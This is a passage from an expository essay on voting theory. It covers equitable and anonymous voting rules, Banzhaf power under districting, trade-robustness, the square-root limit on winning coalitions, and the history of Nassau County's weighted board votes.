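Bartholdi and colleagues also describe the idea in terms of roles. For example, a university may write the rules for its hiring committees before it knows who will serve on them, so the rules mention only a chair and ordinary members. Two roles are equivalent if, under any assignment of people to roles, the voter in the first role can be moved to the second, and the others reassigned as needed, without changing the voting rule. A rule is equitable if and only if all its roles are equivalent, and anonymous if and only if all assignments produce the same rule.

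A voter who could choose any of the nine places would have no reason to prefer one, even if an opponent then assigned everyone else. Once he has a place, however, he may care a great deal about who shares his district. Equity applies only to single voters, not to pairs. Voters 1 and 2 share a district, and no relabelling that preserves every result can separate them, so their pair has a different role from that of voters 1 and 4, who are in different districts.

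In an equitable rule, all voters have the same Banzhaf power because, for any two voters, the relabelling turns every case in which one is pivotal into a case in which the other is. Bhatnagar (2020), cited by Bartholdi and colleagues, proves that voters can also have equal Banzhaf power under a rule that is not equitable.

Equity here depends on the districts being the same size. If the third district had five voters instead of three, each of its voters would be pivotal within the district with probability 6/16, compared with 1/2 in a district of three. The other two districts disagree with probability 1/2, so a voter's Banzhaf power would be 3/16 in the large district and 1/4 in the small ones.

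### What the districts change

Four voters are enough to win if they form a majority in each of two districts. There are three ways to choose the two districts and three ways to choose two voters in each, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 winning coalitions of four. Three voters can't win, because they can't form a majority in two districts.

An inversion is a result in which the option with fewer individual votes wins. Here that can happen only when the vote is 5 to 4. Each of the 27 four-voter coalitions can defeat the other five voters for either A or B, so inversions occur in 54 of the 512 possible vote patterns, or 10.5%. Among the 252 patterns with a 5 to 4 split, the share is 21.4%. The share is also 21.4% if the votes stay fixed and the boundaries vary, because 60 of the 280 ways to divide nine people into three districts of three let a given group of four defeat the other five.

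The districts also reduce every voter's Banzhaf power by about 8.6%. Under majority rule, a voter is pivotal when the other eight split evenly, which has probability 70/256, or about 0.273. With districts, he is pivotal when the other two voters in his district disagree and the other two districts also disagree. Each of these has probability 1/2, so his power is 1/4.

This is possible because Banzhaf powers don't have to add up to a fixed total. A voter who is pivotal always gets the result he votes for. A voter who is not pivotal gets it half the time, since the result doesn't depend on his coin toss. His probability of being on the winning side is therefore

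1/2 + (Banzhaf power)/2

On average, majority rule puts 5.730 of the nine voters on the winning side, and the districts put 5.625. The difference is 54/512, exactly the probability of an inversion, because each inversion satisfies four voters where majority rule would have satisfied five. The voting power lost under districts is therefore due entirely to inversions.

The loss grows with the number and size of the districts. Suppose there are m districts with k voters each, where both numbers are odd and large, and n = mk voters in all. For a large odd electorate of size n, the probability that the other voters split evenly is approximately √(2/(πn)). A voter in a district must be pivotal among k voters, and the district must then be pivotal among m districts, so his power is approximately

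√(2/(πk)) × √(2/(πm)) = 2/(π√n)

Dividing this by √(2/(πn)) gives √(2/π), or about 0.798. Each voter thus has about 20% less power than under majority rule, regardless of the exact number of districts, as long as there are many districts and many voters in each.

The smallest winning coalition contains (k + 1)/2 voters in each of (m + 1)/2 districts. Its share of the electorate is (1 + 1/m)(1 + 1/k)/4, which falls toward one quarter as m and k grow.

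| Districts × voters in each | Smallest share of voters that can win | Banzhaf power, compared with majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 44.4% | 91.4% |
| 5 × 5 | 36.0% | 87.2% |
| 9 × 9 | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| 101 × 101 | 25.5% | 80.2% |
| Limit | 25% | 79.8% |

Inversions also become more common. With many large districts and each voter choosing by a fair coin toss, A's lead in votes and its lead in districts approximately follow a joint normal distribution with correlation √(2/π). The two leads have opposite signs with probability arccos(√(2/π))/π, so about 21% of such elections are inversions.

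### The swap test

No weighted rule gives the same results as the three districts. The coalitions {1, 2, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 5, 6} both win, because each has a majority in the first two districts. Exchanging voter 4 from the first coalition for voter 3 from the second produces {1, 2, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 5, 6}. Both of these lose, because each has a majority in only one district.

The exchange leaves the coalitions' combined votes unchanged, so no weights fit the rule. This is the simplest case of Taylor and Zwicker's swap test, called trade robustness, which allows a list of winning coalitions of any length, with repeats. They proved in 1992 that a rule has a weighted form if and only if exchanges of members can never turn such a list into a list of losing coalitions. *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games* (Gvozdeva and Slinko, 2009) restates the theorem.

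Every rule that passes the test has a weighted form. Such a form exists exactly when some set of weights makes every winning coalition heavier than every losing one, and each of these comparisons is a linear inequality. If no weights satisfy all the inequalities, a standard theorem implies that some of them, possibly repeated, add up to 0 > 0. Each voter must then appear equally often in the winning and the losing coalitions of that sum, so exchanging members turns the winning coalitions into the losing ones, and the rule fails the test.

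Taylor and Zwicker also proved that, with n voters, it is enough to check lists of up to 2^(2ⁿ) coalitions. Gvozdeva and Slinko reduced this limit to (n + 1)n^(n/2). For nine voters, that lowers it from 2⁵¹² to 196,830. The search is often short, because most rules without weights fail on a list of just two coalitions, as the three-district rule does.

A second proof covers every equitable rule. Suppose some weights reproduce such a rule. Any relabelling of the voters that never changes the result turns these weights into another set that also reproduces the rule, and the average of all these sets reproduces it too. The average gives everyone the same weight, because every voter occupies every place equally often across the relabellings. The rule therefore depends only on the number of votes, which makes it anonymous. So weights can express an equitable rule only if it is anonymous, and if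 it is also neutral and strategy-proof, it must be majority rule.

Gvozdeva and Slinko also study a weaker kind of representation, in which coalitions above the quota must win, coalitions below it must lose, and those exactly at the quota may do either. The three-district rule doesn't have this kind of representation either. Averaging would again give all nine voters the same weight, but some groups of four win and some groups of five lose, so no quota can fit both.

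### Nested majorities

Majority votes nested inside majority votes can express rules that weights can't. They can express every neutral, strategy-proof rule if one person may hold several seats and cast the same vote in each. Bernard Monjardet proved this in the 1970s, and Loeb (2017) gives a short proof in *A New Proof of Monjardet's Median Theorem*. The theorem is about what game theorists call strong simple games. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou point out that these are the same as the neutral, strategy-proof rules.

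Take a committee in which the chair has two votes, three members have one each, and three votes win. The same rule results from filling the nine seats of the three-district system with only four people:

- District 1: the chair, member 1 and member 2
- District 2: the chair, member 1 and member 3
- District 3: the chair, member 2 and member 3

If the chair and one member agree, they control the two districts they share. If all three members oppose the chair, they win every district. Although all seats carry equal weight, the chair has more power than any one member because the chair sits in three districts and each member in two.

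The hiring committee's rule is also a nested majority, and each of the seven professors appears in it only once. The committee's decision is the majority of professor 1, professor 2 and a panel. The panel's vote is the majority of professor 3, professor 4 and a smaller panel of professors 5, 6 and 7.

The proof of the theorem for any neutral, strategy-proof rule other than a dictatorship uses three voters x, y and z who are not dummies, and three variants of the rule. The first variant uses a copy of y's ballot in place of x's, the second a copy of z's in place of y's, and the third a copy of x's in place of z's. The original rule's result is always the majority of the three variants' results.

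If x, y and z all agree, copying changes nothing. Otherwise, two of them agree. Suppose x votes for A, and y and z vote for B. The second variant gives the original result, because y already agrees with z. If A won originally, it still wins in the third variant, which moves z's vote to A. If B won originally, it still wins in the first variant, which moves x's vote to B. So at least two variants give the original result. The other cases work the same way.

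In each variant, the voter whose ballot is a copy becomes a dummy. Repeating the step creates more dummies until only dictatorships remain, each of which is a single seat.

The construction can be very large. Loeb shows that n − 3 levels of majority voting are enough for any such rule with n ≥ 6 voters. For nine voters, that means at most six levels and 3⁶ = 729 seats. He also shows that, as n grows, some rules need at least about 0.63n levels. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding the structure of these rules than for running a committee.

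### A bargain between opponents

Under the three-district rule, no voter can gain by lying alone, and no group can make all its members better off by lying. But two voters who want opposite results may each expect to gain from a joint lie, even though there is only one decision.

Suppose voter 5, in the second district, prefers A, and voter 9, in the third, prefers B. Voter 5 offers to vote for B if voter 9 votes for A. Voter 5 gains if the third district is close and the second is not. For example, suppose the first district chooses A, voters 4 and 6 both choose B, and voters 7 and 8 disagree. If everyone votes honestly, B wins the second and third districts and so the election. After the exchange, the second district still chooses B, but the third chooses A, so A wins. Voter 9 gains in the opposite case, where the second district is close and the third is not. Both may therefore accept,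 each believing that the other's district is the close one.

If the other seven voters tossed coins, the exchange would turn a win for B into a win for A with probability 1/8, turn a win for A into a win for B with the same probability, and otherwise change nothing. The agreement is in effect a bet about which district is close. The two voters can't both win the bet, so the agreement doesn't contradict the result that no group can gain from a joint lie. If they held the same beliefs about the other voters, they couldn't even both expect to gain, because whatever makes A more likely makes B less likely.

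Majority rule gives them nothing to bet on. Whether they vote honestly or exchange votes, the pair contributes one vote to each option.

In *Robust group strategy-proofness*, Kivinen and Tumennasan (2021) developed a general condition that excludes such agreements. It applies to any group whose members agree on what each will report, while everyone else reports honestly. A member's type is his true preference, and each type may hold any belief about other people's preferences.

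1. A type provides one tier of reasoning for the agreement if, under some belief, it would do better with the agreed reports than with honest ones.
2. A type provides k + 1 tiers if this is true for some belief under which the other members all have types that provide k tiers.
3. The group rationalizes the agreement if every member has a type that provides infinitely many tiers.

A rule is robustly group strategy-proof if no group can rationalize any agreement, but voters 5 and 9 can rationalize theirs. Voter 5 only needs to believe that voter 9 prefers B and that the third district is close, and voter 9 can hold the corresponding belief about voter 5 and the second district. Neither has to be wrong about the other's preference.

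The tiers exclude agreements that a member would accept only if he were mistaken about another member's preferences. If a member can gain only when his partner has a preference that would make the partner refuse, then the partner's acceptance shows that the member won't gain, which gives him a reason to withdraw.

Kivinen (2023), in *On the manipulability of equitable voting rules*, applied this approach to votes between two options. His condition ℓ-RGSP is robust group strategy-proofness for groups of at most ℓ voters. FRGSP, or fine robust group strategy-proofness, is a variant that also allows voters to hold different beliefs. He considers rules with pairwise equity, which is weaker than anonymity and requires that certain permutations of the voters preserve the result. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou describe pairwise equity as a slightly different version of the equity that Bartholdi and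 colleagues defined. Kivinen's main theorem is that, under conditions he calls mild, a pairwise equitable rule is anonymous if and only if it satisfies 2-RGSP, and that the same equivalence holds for 3-RGSP and for FRGSP.

A short argument connects this theorem to the swap test for pairs of voters with strict preferences, using equity as Bartholdi and colleagues define it. Under a strategy-proof rule, two voters who want the same option can't gain by lying. If they want different options and only one of them lies, he helps the other and hurts himself. The only agreement that could attract both is therefore an exchange of votes.

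Suppose voter i wants A and voter j wants B. Voter i can gain from an exchange only if some set S of other A supporters would win with j's vote but not with i's. Voter j can gain only if another set T would win with i's vote but not with j's. Then S with j and T with i are both winning coalitions for A, and exchanging i and j makes both lose. The two opponents can therefore rationalize a bargain exactly when they fail the simplest, one-for-one swap test. Kivinen likewise shows that 2-RGSP is equivalent to passing this test ("swap-robustness") combined with a second condition, comonotonicity.

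If no pair of voters can make such a bargain, then for any two voters, one's support is always at least as useful to A as the other's, so the whole electorate can be ranked by usefulness. Any relabelling of voters that never changes the result must preserve this ranking. In an equitable rule, such a relabelling can move a top-ranked voter into any other voter's place, so all voters must have the same rank. Exchanging two voters' ballots therefore never changes the result, which means the rule is anonymous.

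Weighted rules are immune to bargains between pairs for the same reason. If a full professor with four votes supports Ann and an assistant with one vote supports Bob, Ann always loses three votes when they exchange, so the full professor has no reason to agree. Unlike members of the hiring committee, voters in equal districts have equal power, but pairs from different districts can bargain. Among neutral, strategy-proof rules, only majority rule gives all voters equal roles and prevents bargains between pairs.

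Larger groups can rationalize odder agreements, even under majority rule. Suppose that four of the nine voters agree that two of them will vote for A and two for B, whatever they prefer. A member who prefers A may believe that the other three members prefer B and that three of the five outsiders prefer A. Honest voting would then give A four votes, and the agreement would give it five, which is a majority. A member who prefers B may believe that the other three members and two of the outsiders prefer A, in which case the agreement reduces A's total from five to four. Whichever option a member prefers, some belief supports the agreement, so the group can rationalize it. Kivinen's equivalence therefore can't extend to 4-RGSP.

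These results assume that the members keep their promises, which is doubtful in a secret ballot. Because the three-district rule is strategy-proof, voter 5 does best by letting voter 9 vote for A and then voting for A himself. Voter 9 has the same incentive to break the agreement. If both break it, they both vote honestly. An exchange therefore needs trust or a way to check how people voted.

### Districts on a left-right line

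Sometimes there are more than two options, but they have a natural order, such as tax rates from low to high. Suppose each voter has a favourite option and, on either side of it, prefers options closer to it. Each district can then choose the median of its voters' favourites, and the final result can be the median of the districts' choices.

| District | Voters' favourite positions | District's choice |
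|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 6, 7, 10 | 7 |

The final result is 4, but the median of all nine favourites is 6. As in a vote between two options, a majority can lose when voters are divided into districts. Five of the nine voters have favourites above 5, but three of them live in the third district, so the five control only that district.

Kivinen (2025), in *Equitable Voting with Many Alternatives*, shows that this median of medians is equitable and that voters can't manipulate it. To see why a single voter can't gain by lying, suppose his favourite is to the right of his district's choice. He can only move that choice left, which either moves the final result left or leaves it unchanged. The result can move only if the district's choice was at or to the right of it, so the voter's favourite was also to the right of the result, and the lie moves the result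 further from what he wants. The same reasoning applies if his favourite is to the left of his district's choice, and a voter whose favourite is his district's choice can't gain either.

Kivinen also shows that the median of medians is not a generalized median voter rule. Such rules take the median of the voters' favourites and some fixed positions, so they are anonymous. If the voters at 4 and 8 exchanged reports, the list of nine favourites would stay the same, but the districts would choose 2, 8 and 7, and the final result would move from 4 to 7. The median of medians is therefore not anonymous.

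## Rules with equal roles in which very few voters can win

With nine voters in three equal districts, four can be enough to win, and with many large districts the smallest winning coalition approaches a quarter of the electorate. Bartholdi and colleagues found other neutral, strategy-proof rules that give every voter the same role, in which the share of voters needed to win falls towards zero as the electorate grows. They also proved that the number needed under any such rule is never below the square root of the number of voters.

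### Three ways to build small winning coalitions

One way to let fewer voters win is to add more tiers. Suppose a country has three regions, each region has three districts, and each district has three voters. Each district follows its majority, each region follows the majority of its districts, and the country follows the majority of its regions. An option can then win with two voters in each of two districts in each of two regions, which is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 27 voters.

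Each added tier triples the number of voters but only doubles the number needed to win. With n voters, the smallest winning coalition has n^(log 2/log 3) members, or about n^0.63. After ten tiers, 1,024 of 59,049 voters, or 1.7%, can win. Dividing by three at every tier gives the smallest winning coalition. If nine voters form a single group, five must agree, but if they form three groups of three, four are enough. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that no equitable rule of this nested kind, with one seat per voter, has a winning coalition smaller than n^(log 2/log 3).

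A second construction places 100 members of a university in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. Each row is a department and each column is a university-wide committee, so everyone belongs to one of each. An option wins if at least one department and at least one committee support it unanimously. If neither option has such support, the majority decides. (With an even number of voters the majority vote can tie, which Bartholdi and colleagues allow.)

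A department and a committee share one member, so together they have 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 people, who can defeat the other 81. The two options can't both win this way, because the person who sits in A's department and on B's committee would have to vote for both. All members have the same role, since swapping two departments or two committees never changes the result. The rule is strategy-proof because an extra vote for A can make a department or committee unanimous for A, or stop one from being unanimous for B, but can never hurt A.

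The grid works well only if the number of voters is the product of two numbers of similar size. For a prime number such as 101, the only grid is a single line. The third construction, which works for any number of voters, arranges them in a circle. The option with the longest unbroken run of votes wins, and the majority decides if the longest runs for A and B are equal.

With 101 voters, 20 can win. Eleven of them sit in places 0 to 10, and the other nine sit in places 11, 22, 33 and so on up to 99. Together, the 20 leave no gap of more than ten places, so their opponents can't form a run of eleven. In general, if s is the square root of n rounded up, 2s − 1 voters are enough.

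Bartholdi and colleagues word this rule slightly differently, so that the majority decides whenever two runs tie for longest, even if both are for the same option. Taken literally, this wording isn't strategy-proof. Suppose the votes around a circle of 19 are AAA BB ABA BB ABB ABB ABB. A wins with its run of three. If the B voter in the middle of ABA switches to A, there are two runs of three A's, so the majority decides and B wins by ten votes to nine. Comparing each option's longest run avoids this problem, and the same small coalitions still win.

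| Voters | Majority rule | Repeated division into threes | Grid or circle | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 41 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 729 | 365 | 64 | 53 | 27 |
| 59,049 | 29,525 | 1,024 | 485 | 243 |

Bartholdi and colleagues show that if the number of voters is prime, then under any equitable rule the voters can be seated in a circle so that moving every vote around by the same number of seats never changes the result. An equitable rule meant for electorates of every size will therefore have this symmetry at some sizes.

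### Why the square root is the limit

The proof is short for a rule that stays the same when the n voters are rotated around a circle. If the people in some s places form a winning coalition, then shifting those places k steps around the circle also gives a winning coalition, for every k from 0 to n − 1. Any two winning coalitions share a member, so for each k, some place in the original coalition must lie exactly k steps after another (or after itself, when k is 0). There are s² ordered pairs of places in the coalition, and each pair accounts for only one value of k. Therefore s² ≥ n, and s is at least √n.

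Many equitable rules have no such circle, but a count from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, can replace the rotations. Suppose that exactly G relabellings of the electorate never change the result. In an equitable rule with n voters, exactly G/n of these relabellings send any given voter v to any given place w. To see why, take one that sends v to w. Applying it after each relabelling that leaves v in place produces all those that send v to w, each exactly once. The same number therefore send v to each of the n places, so that number is G/n.

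Each of the G relabellings turns a winning coalition of s members into another winning coalition, and the two must overlap. So each relabelling sends some member of the original coalition to a member's place. For each of the s² pairs of a member and a member's place, G/n relabellings send that member to that place. Together the pairs account for at most s² × G/n relabellings, which must be at least G, so again s² ≥ n. In the rule with three districts of three, 144 of the 1,296 relabellings send a given voter to a given place. The nine pairs in a coalition of three could account for at most 9 × 144 = 1,296 relabellings, which is just enough, but the smallest winning coalition has four members.

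Some rules reach the limit. For example, suppose seven voters sit in a circle, in places 0 to 6, and the voters in places 0, 1 and 3 win whenever they agree. So does each of the six other groups formed by rotating these places around the circle. The clockwise distances from one member of a group to another are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each occurring exactly once, so any two groups share exactly one voter. However the seven vote, at least one group agrees. Three is √7 rounded up, so no equitable rule for seven voters has a smaller winning coalition. Bartholdi and colleagues give a similar construction for q² + q + 1 voters, where q is prime and q + 1 voters can win. When q is 101, 102 of 10,303 voters can win.

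In an electorate of 140 million, the limit is about 11,800 voters, or fewer than one in 10,000. Under the circle rule, a group of fewer than 24,000 voters can win.

### Can such a rule be fair?

It seems odd to call a rule fair if 12,000 organised people could defeat 140 million. Bartholdi and colleagues reply that 12,000 is still a large number of people to coordinate, and that a group of roughly this size can usually decide a majority vote as well. If everyone else votes by tossing a coin, one option typically leads the other by about √n votes. A bloc of 11,833 voters would get its way 84% of the time, and a bloc twice as large 98% of the time.

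The second reply depends heavily on the assumption that the other voters toss coins. If they instead split 51% to 49%, the lead is 2.8 million votes, and a bloc of 12,000 makes no difference under majority rule. Under the grid or the circle, the right small group wins even if everyone else votes against it.

Only 100 groups of 19 can win in the university's grid, out of about 1.3 × 10²⁰ possible groups of that size, so a campaign can't recruit just any 19 supporters. But the members of a department and a committee already meet regularly, which makes them easier to organise than 19 strangers. Whoever assigns the places could also put allies in the same row and column. Bartholdi and colleagues keep manipulation separate from equity and suggest studying how the two interact.

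The size of the smallest winning coalition is also a poor guide to ordinary elections. If the 100 university members vote by coin toss, the chance that everyone in some department and some committee votes for the same option is less than 1 in 2,600, so the majority nearly always decides. The circle, by contrast, would often defeat a clear majority even if nobody tried to exploit it. Suppose each of 140 million voters independently prefers A with probability 51%. The longest runs typically contain fewer than 30 people, and B wins about one time in five, although it has 2.8 million fewer votes on average.

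### Equal roles for pairs and larger groups

A stronger condition rules out most of these constructions. A rule is k-equitable if any ordered list of k voters can be moved into the places of any other such list, in order, by a relabelling that never changes the result. This is ordinary equity when k = 1 and anonymity when k = n. The grid isn't 2-equitable, because two members of the same department can't take the places of two people who share neither a department nor a committee. The rule for seven voters is 2-equitable but not 3-equitable, because three people who form a winning group can't take the places of three who don't.

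Bartholdi and colleagues prove that for almost all numbers of voters, majority rule is the only 2-equitable rule that is neutral and responds positively to support. "Almost all" means that the share of exceptions among the numbers up to N falls to zero as N grows. There are infinitely many exceptions, and some large electorates have 3-equitable rules with small winning coalitions. For 4-equitable rules, any exception has at most 24 voters, and for 6-equitable rules there are no exceptions.

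The proof begins with relabellings of the voters made up of an even number of swaps. If none of these changes the result, no coalition smaller than half the electorate can win. If one could, some relabelling would move it onto voters outside it, producing two winning coalitions with no member in common, which is impossible. Any exception must therefore come from a smaller collection of relabellings that can still move any k voters to any k places.

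The proof that no such collection exists for k = 6, whatever the number of voters, relies on a complete list of the possibilities. That list comes from the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The finite simple groups are the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, the groups of Lie type and 26 exceptional groups. The 26 include the Mathieu groups, which are the reason for the possible exceptions with k = 4 and k = 5. Hundreds of mathematicians worked on the classification, in thousands of papers. Harper (2026), in *Permutation groups, derangements and connections*, dates its completion to 2004 and reports that a full proof in the proof-checking language Lean was announced in October 2026.

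### Equal power without equal roles

Bhatnagar (2019), in *Voting Rules That Are Unbiased But Not Transitive-Symmetric*, calls a rule unbiased if, for every probability p, all voters are equally likely to be pivotal when each independently votes for A with probability p. Equal Banzhaf power requires this only for p = 1/2.

His example of an unbiased rule without equal roles has eleven voters, each with four contacts. Any two voters who aren't in contact with each other share a contact. A voter and his four contacts win if all five agree, and otherwise the majority decides. Any two of these groups of five overlap, so two groups can't win for opposite options. The rule differs from majority rule only when one of these groups votes one way and the other six voters vote the other way.

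Each voter belongs to exactly five of the groups, so all voters have the same Banzhaf power, 250/1,024, compared with 252/1,024 under majority rule. But the network is so irregular that any relabelling of the voters that moves anyone changes the result of some vote, which means no two voters have the same role. Bhatnagar also proves that such rules exist for every sufficiently large odd number of voters.

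*Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) gives an example with nine voters and nine special groups of four, where each voter belongs to four of the groups. The voters' roles differ because of how the groups overlap. Among voter 1's four groups, only one pair shares no member besides voter 1, whereas three pairs of voter 2's groups share no member besides voter 2.

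The square-root limit requires only equal power in Bhatnagar's sense. Suppose there are n voters and m smallest winning coalitions, each with s members. In an unbiased rule, every voter belongs to the same number of these coalitions, ms/n. The s members of any one coalition therefore belong to at most s × ms/n = ms²/n coalitions in total. Since all m coalitions must overlap with that one, ms²/n is at least m, so s is at least √n.

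### Even numbers of voters

With an even number of voters, majority rule can tie. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, proposes rules that always produce a winner and satisfy anonymity and neutrality on every profile where that is possible. With two options, it is impossible only at exact ties, so majority rule with a casting vote for the chair meets this standard. But the chair then has more power than the other members. In a committee of six, the chair's Banzhaf power is 0.625 and each other member's is 0.25.

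Six people can avoid ties and still have equal roles. Seat five of them around a table and the sixth in the middle. If the vote is 3 to 3, the winning side is the one that consists of either:

- the person in the middle and two neighbours at the table; or
- two neighbours and the person sitting opposite them.

There are ten such groups of three, and exactly one side of every 3 to 3 split is among them. The person in the middle has the same role as everyone else, because the list of ten groups stays the same if he swaps places with someone at the table and that person's two neighbours swap with each other. Each of the six members has a Banzhaf power of 0.3125. The total is the same as with a casting vote, but here the members share it equally.

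With four people this is impossible. There are three ways to split them into two pairs, and one pair in each split must win. The three winning pairs have six places in all, which four people can't share equally. In general, the winning groups that include any given voter would have to make up exactly one quarter of all the groups that contain half the electorate. When the number of voters is a power of 2, this is impossible because the total number of such groups isn't divisible by four. For any other even number of voters, it is divisible by four.

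Isbell (1960), in *Homogeneous games. II*, studied which other even numbers of voters allow a neutral, strategy-proof rule with equal roles and no ties. Suppose a relabelling that moves all the voters around in cycles of even length never changed the result. It would move the half of the electorate made up of every second voter in each cycle onto the other half, so both halves would have to win or both lose. But exactly one of them can win. A rule with equal roles therefore needs a set of relabellings that never change the result and can move any voter to any place, but none of them can move all the voters in even cycles. Harper gives Isbell's proof that a suitable rule exists whenever such a set does.

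Isbell conjectured that if an odd number is multiplied by a large enough power of 2, no such rule exists for the resulting number of voters. The power needed may depend on the odd number. Cameron, Ellis and Raynaud (2018), in *Smallest cyclically covering subspaces*, report that when the odd number is 3, such a rule exists for 6 voters but not for 12, 24, 48 and so on. Their own construction gives rules for 20, 28 and 120 voters, among others. It also shows that no single power of 2 is large enough for every odd number. According to Harper's November 2026 survey, the conjecture is still open.

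The question is easier if voters need only equal power, and Dhar and colleagues answered it for both standard measures of power. With more than one voter, a neutral, strategy-proof rule without ties can give everyone the same Shapley–Shubik index unless the number of voters is a power of 2. It can give everyone the same Banzhaf power unless there are 2, 4 or 8 voters.

| Number of voters | Equal roles | Equal Shapley–Shubik index | Equal Banzhaf power |
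|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | no | no | no |
| 6, 20, 28 | yes | yes | yes |
| 12, 24, 48 | no | yes | yes |
| 16, 32, 64 | no | no | yes |

For twelve voters, the construction uses majority rule except when the vote is 6 to 6. To break ties, it sets one voter aside and seats the other eleven around a circle. Those eleven contain 462 groups of five, which form 42 families, each made up of the eleven rotations of one group. The designer picks any 21 families. In a tie, the side with the voter who was set aside wins if its other five members form a group in one of the chosen families, and otherwise the other side wins. Every voter, including the one set aside, then belongs to exactly 231 of the winning groups of six.

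With 16 voters, such a balance is impossible, because each voter would have to belong to 3,217.5 winning groups of eight. Banzhaf power can still be equal because it depends only on the total number of winning coalitions that contain a voter, so a voter who belongs to fewer of one size can belong to more of another. The Shapley–Shubik index weights coalitions differently by size, and Dhar and colleagues prove that no rule can make those weighted totals equal when the number of voters is a power of 2.

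## The Nassau County board: members whose votes could never matter

Counties in New York State traditionally gave every town one vote on the board of supervisors, whatever its population. In Washington County, a town of 426 people had the same vote as one of 11,012. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) that state legislatures must represent people equally, and New York's highest court soon applied this principle, "one person, one vote", to county boards. Many counties wanted to keep towns as the units of representation, so they gave supervisors votes in proportion to population. Sullivan County's formula was one vote for every 500 inhabitants (*Shilbury v Board of Supervisors*, Sullivan County Democrat). *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (Neaher 1984), a federal appeals court ruling, reports that 24 of the 57 counties outside New York City used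 weighted votes by 1981.

Nassau County, just east of New York City, had used weighted votes since 1917. Its board had six members: two from the town of Hempstead and one each from two smaller towns and two cities. *Franklin v. Mandeville* (Geiler, 1968), a trial court ruling, explains how the county set their votes. Each place received one vote for every 10,000 citizens, ignoring remainders, and every supervisor had at least one. Under the 1960 census, Hempstead would have had 72 of 125 votes. But the county charter barred any town from casting more than half the votes, so in January 1962 the county clerk cut Hempstead's votes to 62, or 31 for each of its supervisors. The six members then had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes.

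### A quota of 58 or 63

John Banzhaf, a lawyer, made the board famous with his 1965 article "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work". The six members' votes add up to 115, so he took the quota to be 58. Any two of the three largest members can win together, because they have at least 59 votes. One of them with all three smaller members has at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56 votes and loses. The three largest members therefore decide everything by majority among themselves. The other three, who represented a fifth of the county's citizens, are dummies, meaning that their votes can never change the outcome. This includes North Hempstead's supervisor, who has 21 votes.

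North Hempstead's supervisor has votes but no voting power. Those votes would change the outcome only if the other members cast between 37 and 57 votes for a measure, and the other members' total is always either at most 35 or at least 59.

The board's real quota, however, was 63. In 1937 the county attorney had decided that nobody could cast the votes that Hempstead lost under the charter, but that they still counted towards the total. A majority therefore meant 63 of 125 votes, as Geiler records. The two Hempstead supervisors together were one vote short and needed a partner, but a city with two votes was enough. With this quota, nobody was a dummy:

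| Member | Share of citizens | Votes | Banzhaf power with quota 58 | Banzhaf power with quota 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (each of two) | 57.1% together | 31 | 16/32 | 15/32 |
| Oyster Bay | 22.4% | 28 | 16/32 | 11/32 |
| North Hempstead | 16.7% | 21 | 0 | 7/32 |
| Long Beach | 2.0% | 2 | 0 | 3/32 |
| Glen Cove | 1.8% | 2 | 0 | 3/32 |

So the best-known example of powerless voters uses the wrong quota. Banzhaf's general point that power is not proportional to votes still holds, since even with a quota of 63, North Hempstead had more than ten times as many votes as Glen Cove but little more than twice the power.

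The higher quota also favoured the status quo. Opponents with 53 of the 115 usable votes could block a measure, and a measure passed under only 25 of the 64 possible vote patterns. The rule was therefore not neutral, though like any weighted rule it was strategy-proof.

### A legal test based on power

New York's highest court adopted Banzhaf's approach in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, a case about Washington and Saratoga counties. Fuld (1967) wrote for the majority that a representative's chance of casting the decisive vote should roughly match the share of the population he represents. A plan would fail this test if a member who represented 60% of the people had 60% of the votes, because he would decide every majority vote alone. It would also fail if a member who represented 5% of the people could never be decisive.

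The judges couldn't tell from the numbers of votes whether the two counties' plans passed. They thought experience wouldn't help either, because the test was what a member's vote could do in theory, not how much influence he had over his colleagues. They therefore required any county that wanted weighted votes to produce a computer analysis first. Judge Breitel dissented because he thought challengers should have to prove a plan unfair, and courts should let counties experiment unless a plan came close to giving one place control.

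### Working backwards from power to votes

A county that has to match board members' voting power to population must work out how many votes to give each member. This is much harder than calculating the power that a given set of votes produces. In *Dobish v. State*, a judge heard an expert present two computer-adjusted plans and accepted that both met the new test.

One method, which Laruelle and Widgrén proposed for the European Union, adjusts the votes step by step:

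1. Give each member votes in proportion to the intended power.
2. Calculate each member's share of Banzhaf power.
3. Divide each member's votes by the ratio of actual to intended power, so that members with too much power lose votes and members with too little gain them.
4. Repeat until the match is close enough.

De Nijs and Wilmer (2012), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation*, found that this procedure often fails to improve on its starting point. A committee of three shows why. Suppose the members should have 50%, 30% and 20% of the power, and a measure needs more than half the votes. The table rescales the votes to add up to 100 after each step:

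| Step | Votes | Share of power |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50, 30, 20 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| After one adjustment | 39, 42, 19 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| After two adjustments | 54, 35, 10 | 100%, 0%, 0% |

The next adjustment would have to divide by zero. The procedure also started with the best answer and then moved away from it. De Nijs and Wilmer note that with three members, weighted rules can produce only four distributions of power: 100–0–0, 50–50–0, 60–20–20 and an equal split. No choice of votes or quota gives 50–30–20, and 60–20–20 is the closest.

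For a small board, a computer can try a large number of combinations. But the time a complete search takes grows so fast with the number of members that de Nijs and Wilmer consider it impractical for, say, a company with 100 shareholders.

### New numbers for an old rule

Gibson (1970), writing for New York's highest court in *Franklin v. Mandeville*, held Nassau's charter unconstitutional because Hempstead had 57.12% of the people but could cast only 49.6% of the votes. The ruling was not based on the small members' lack of power. The court ordered a new plan based on the 1970 census.

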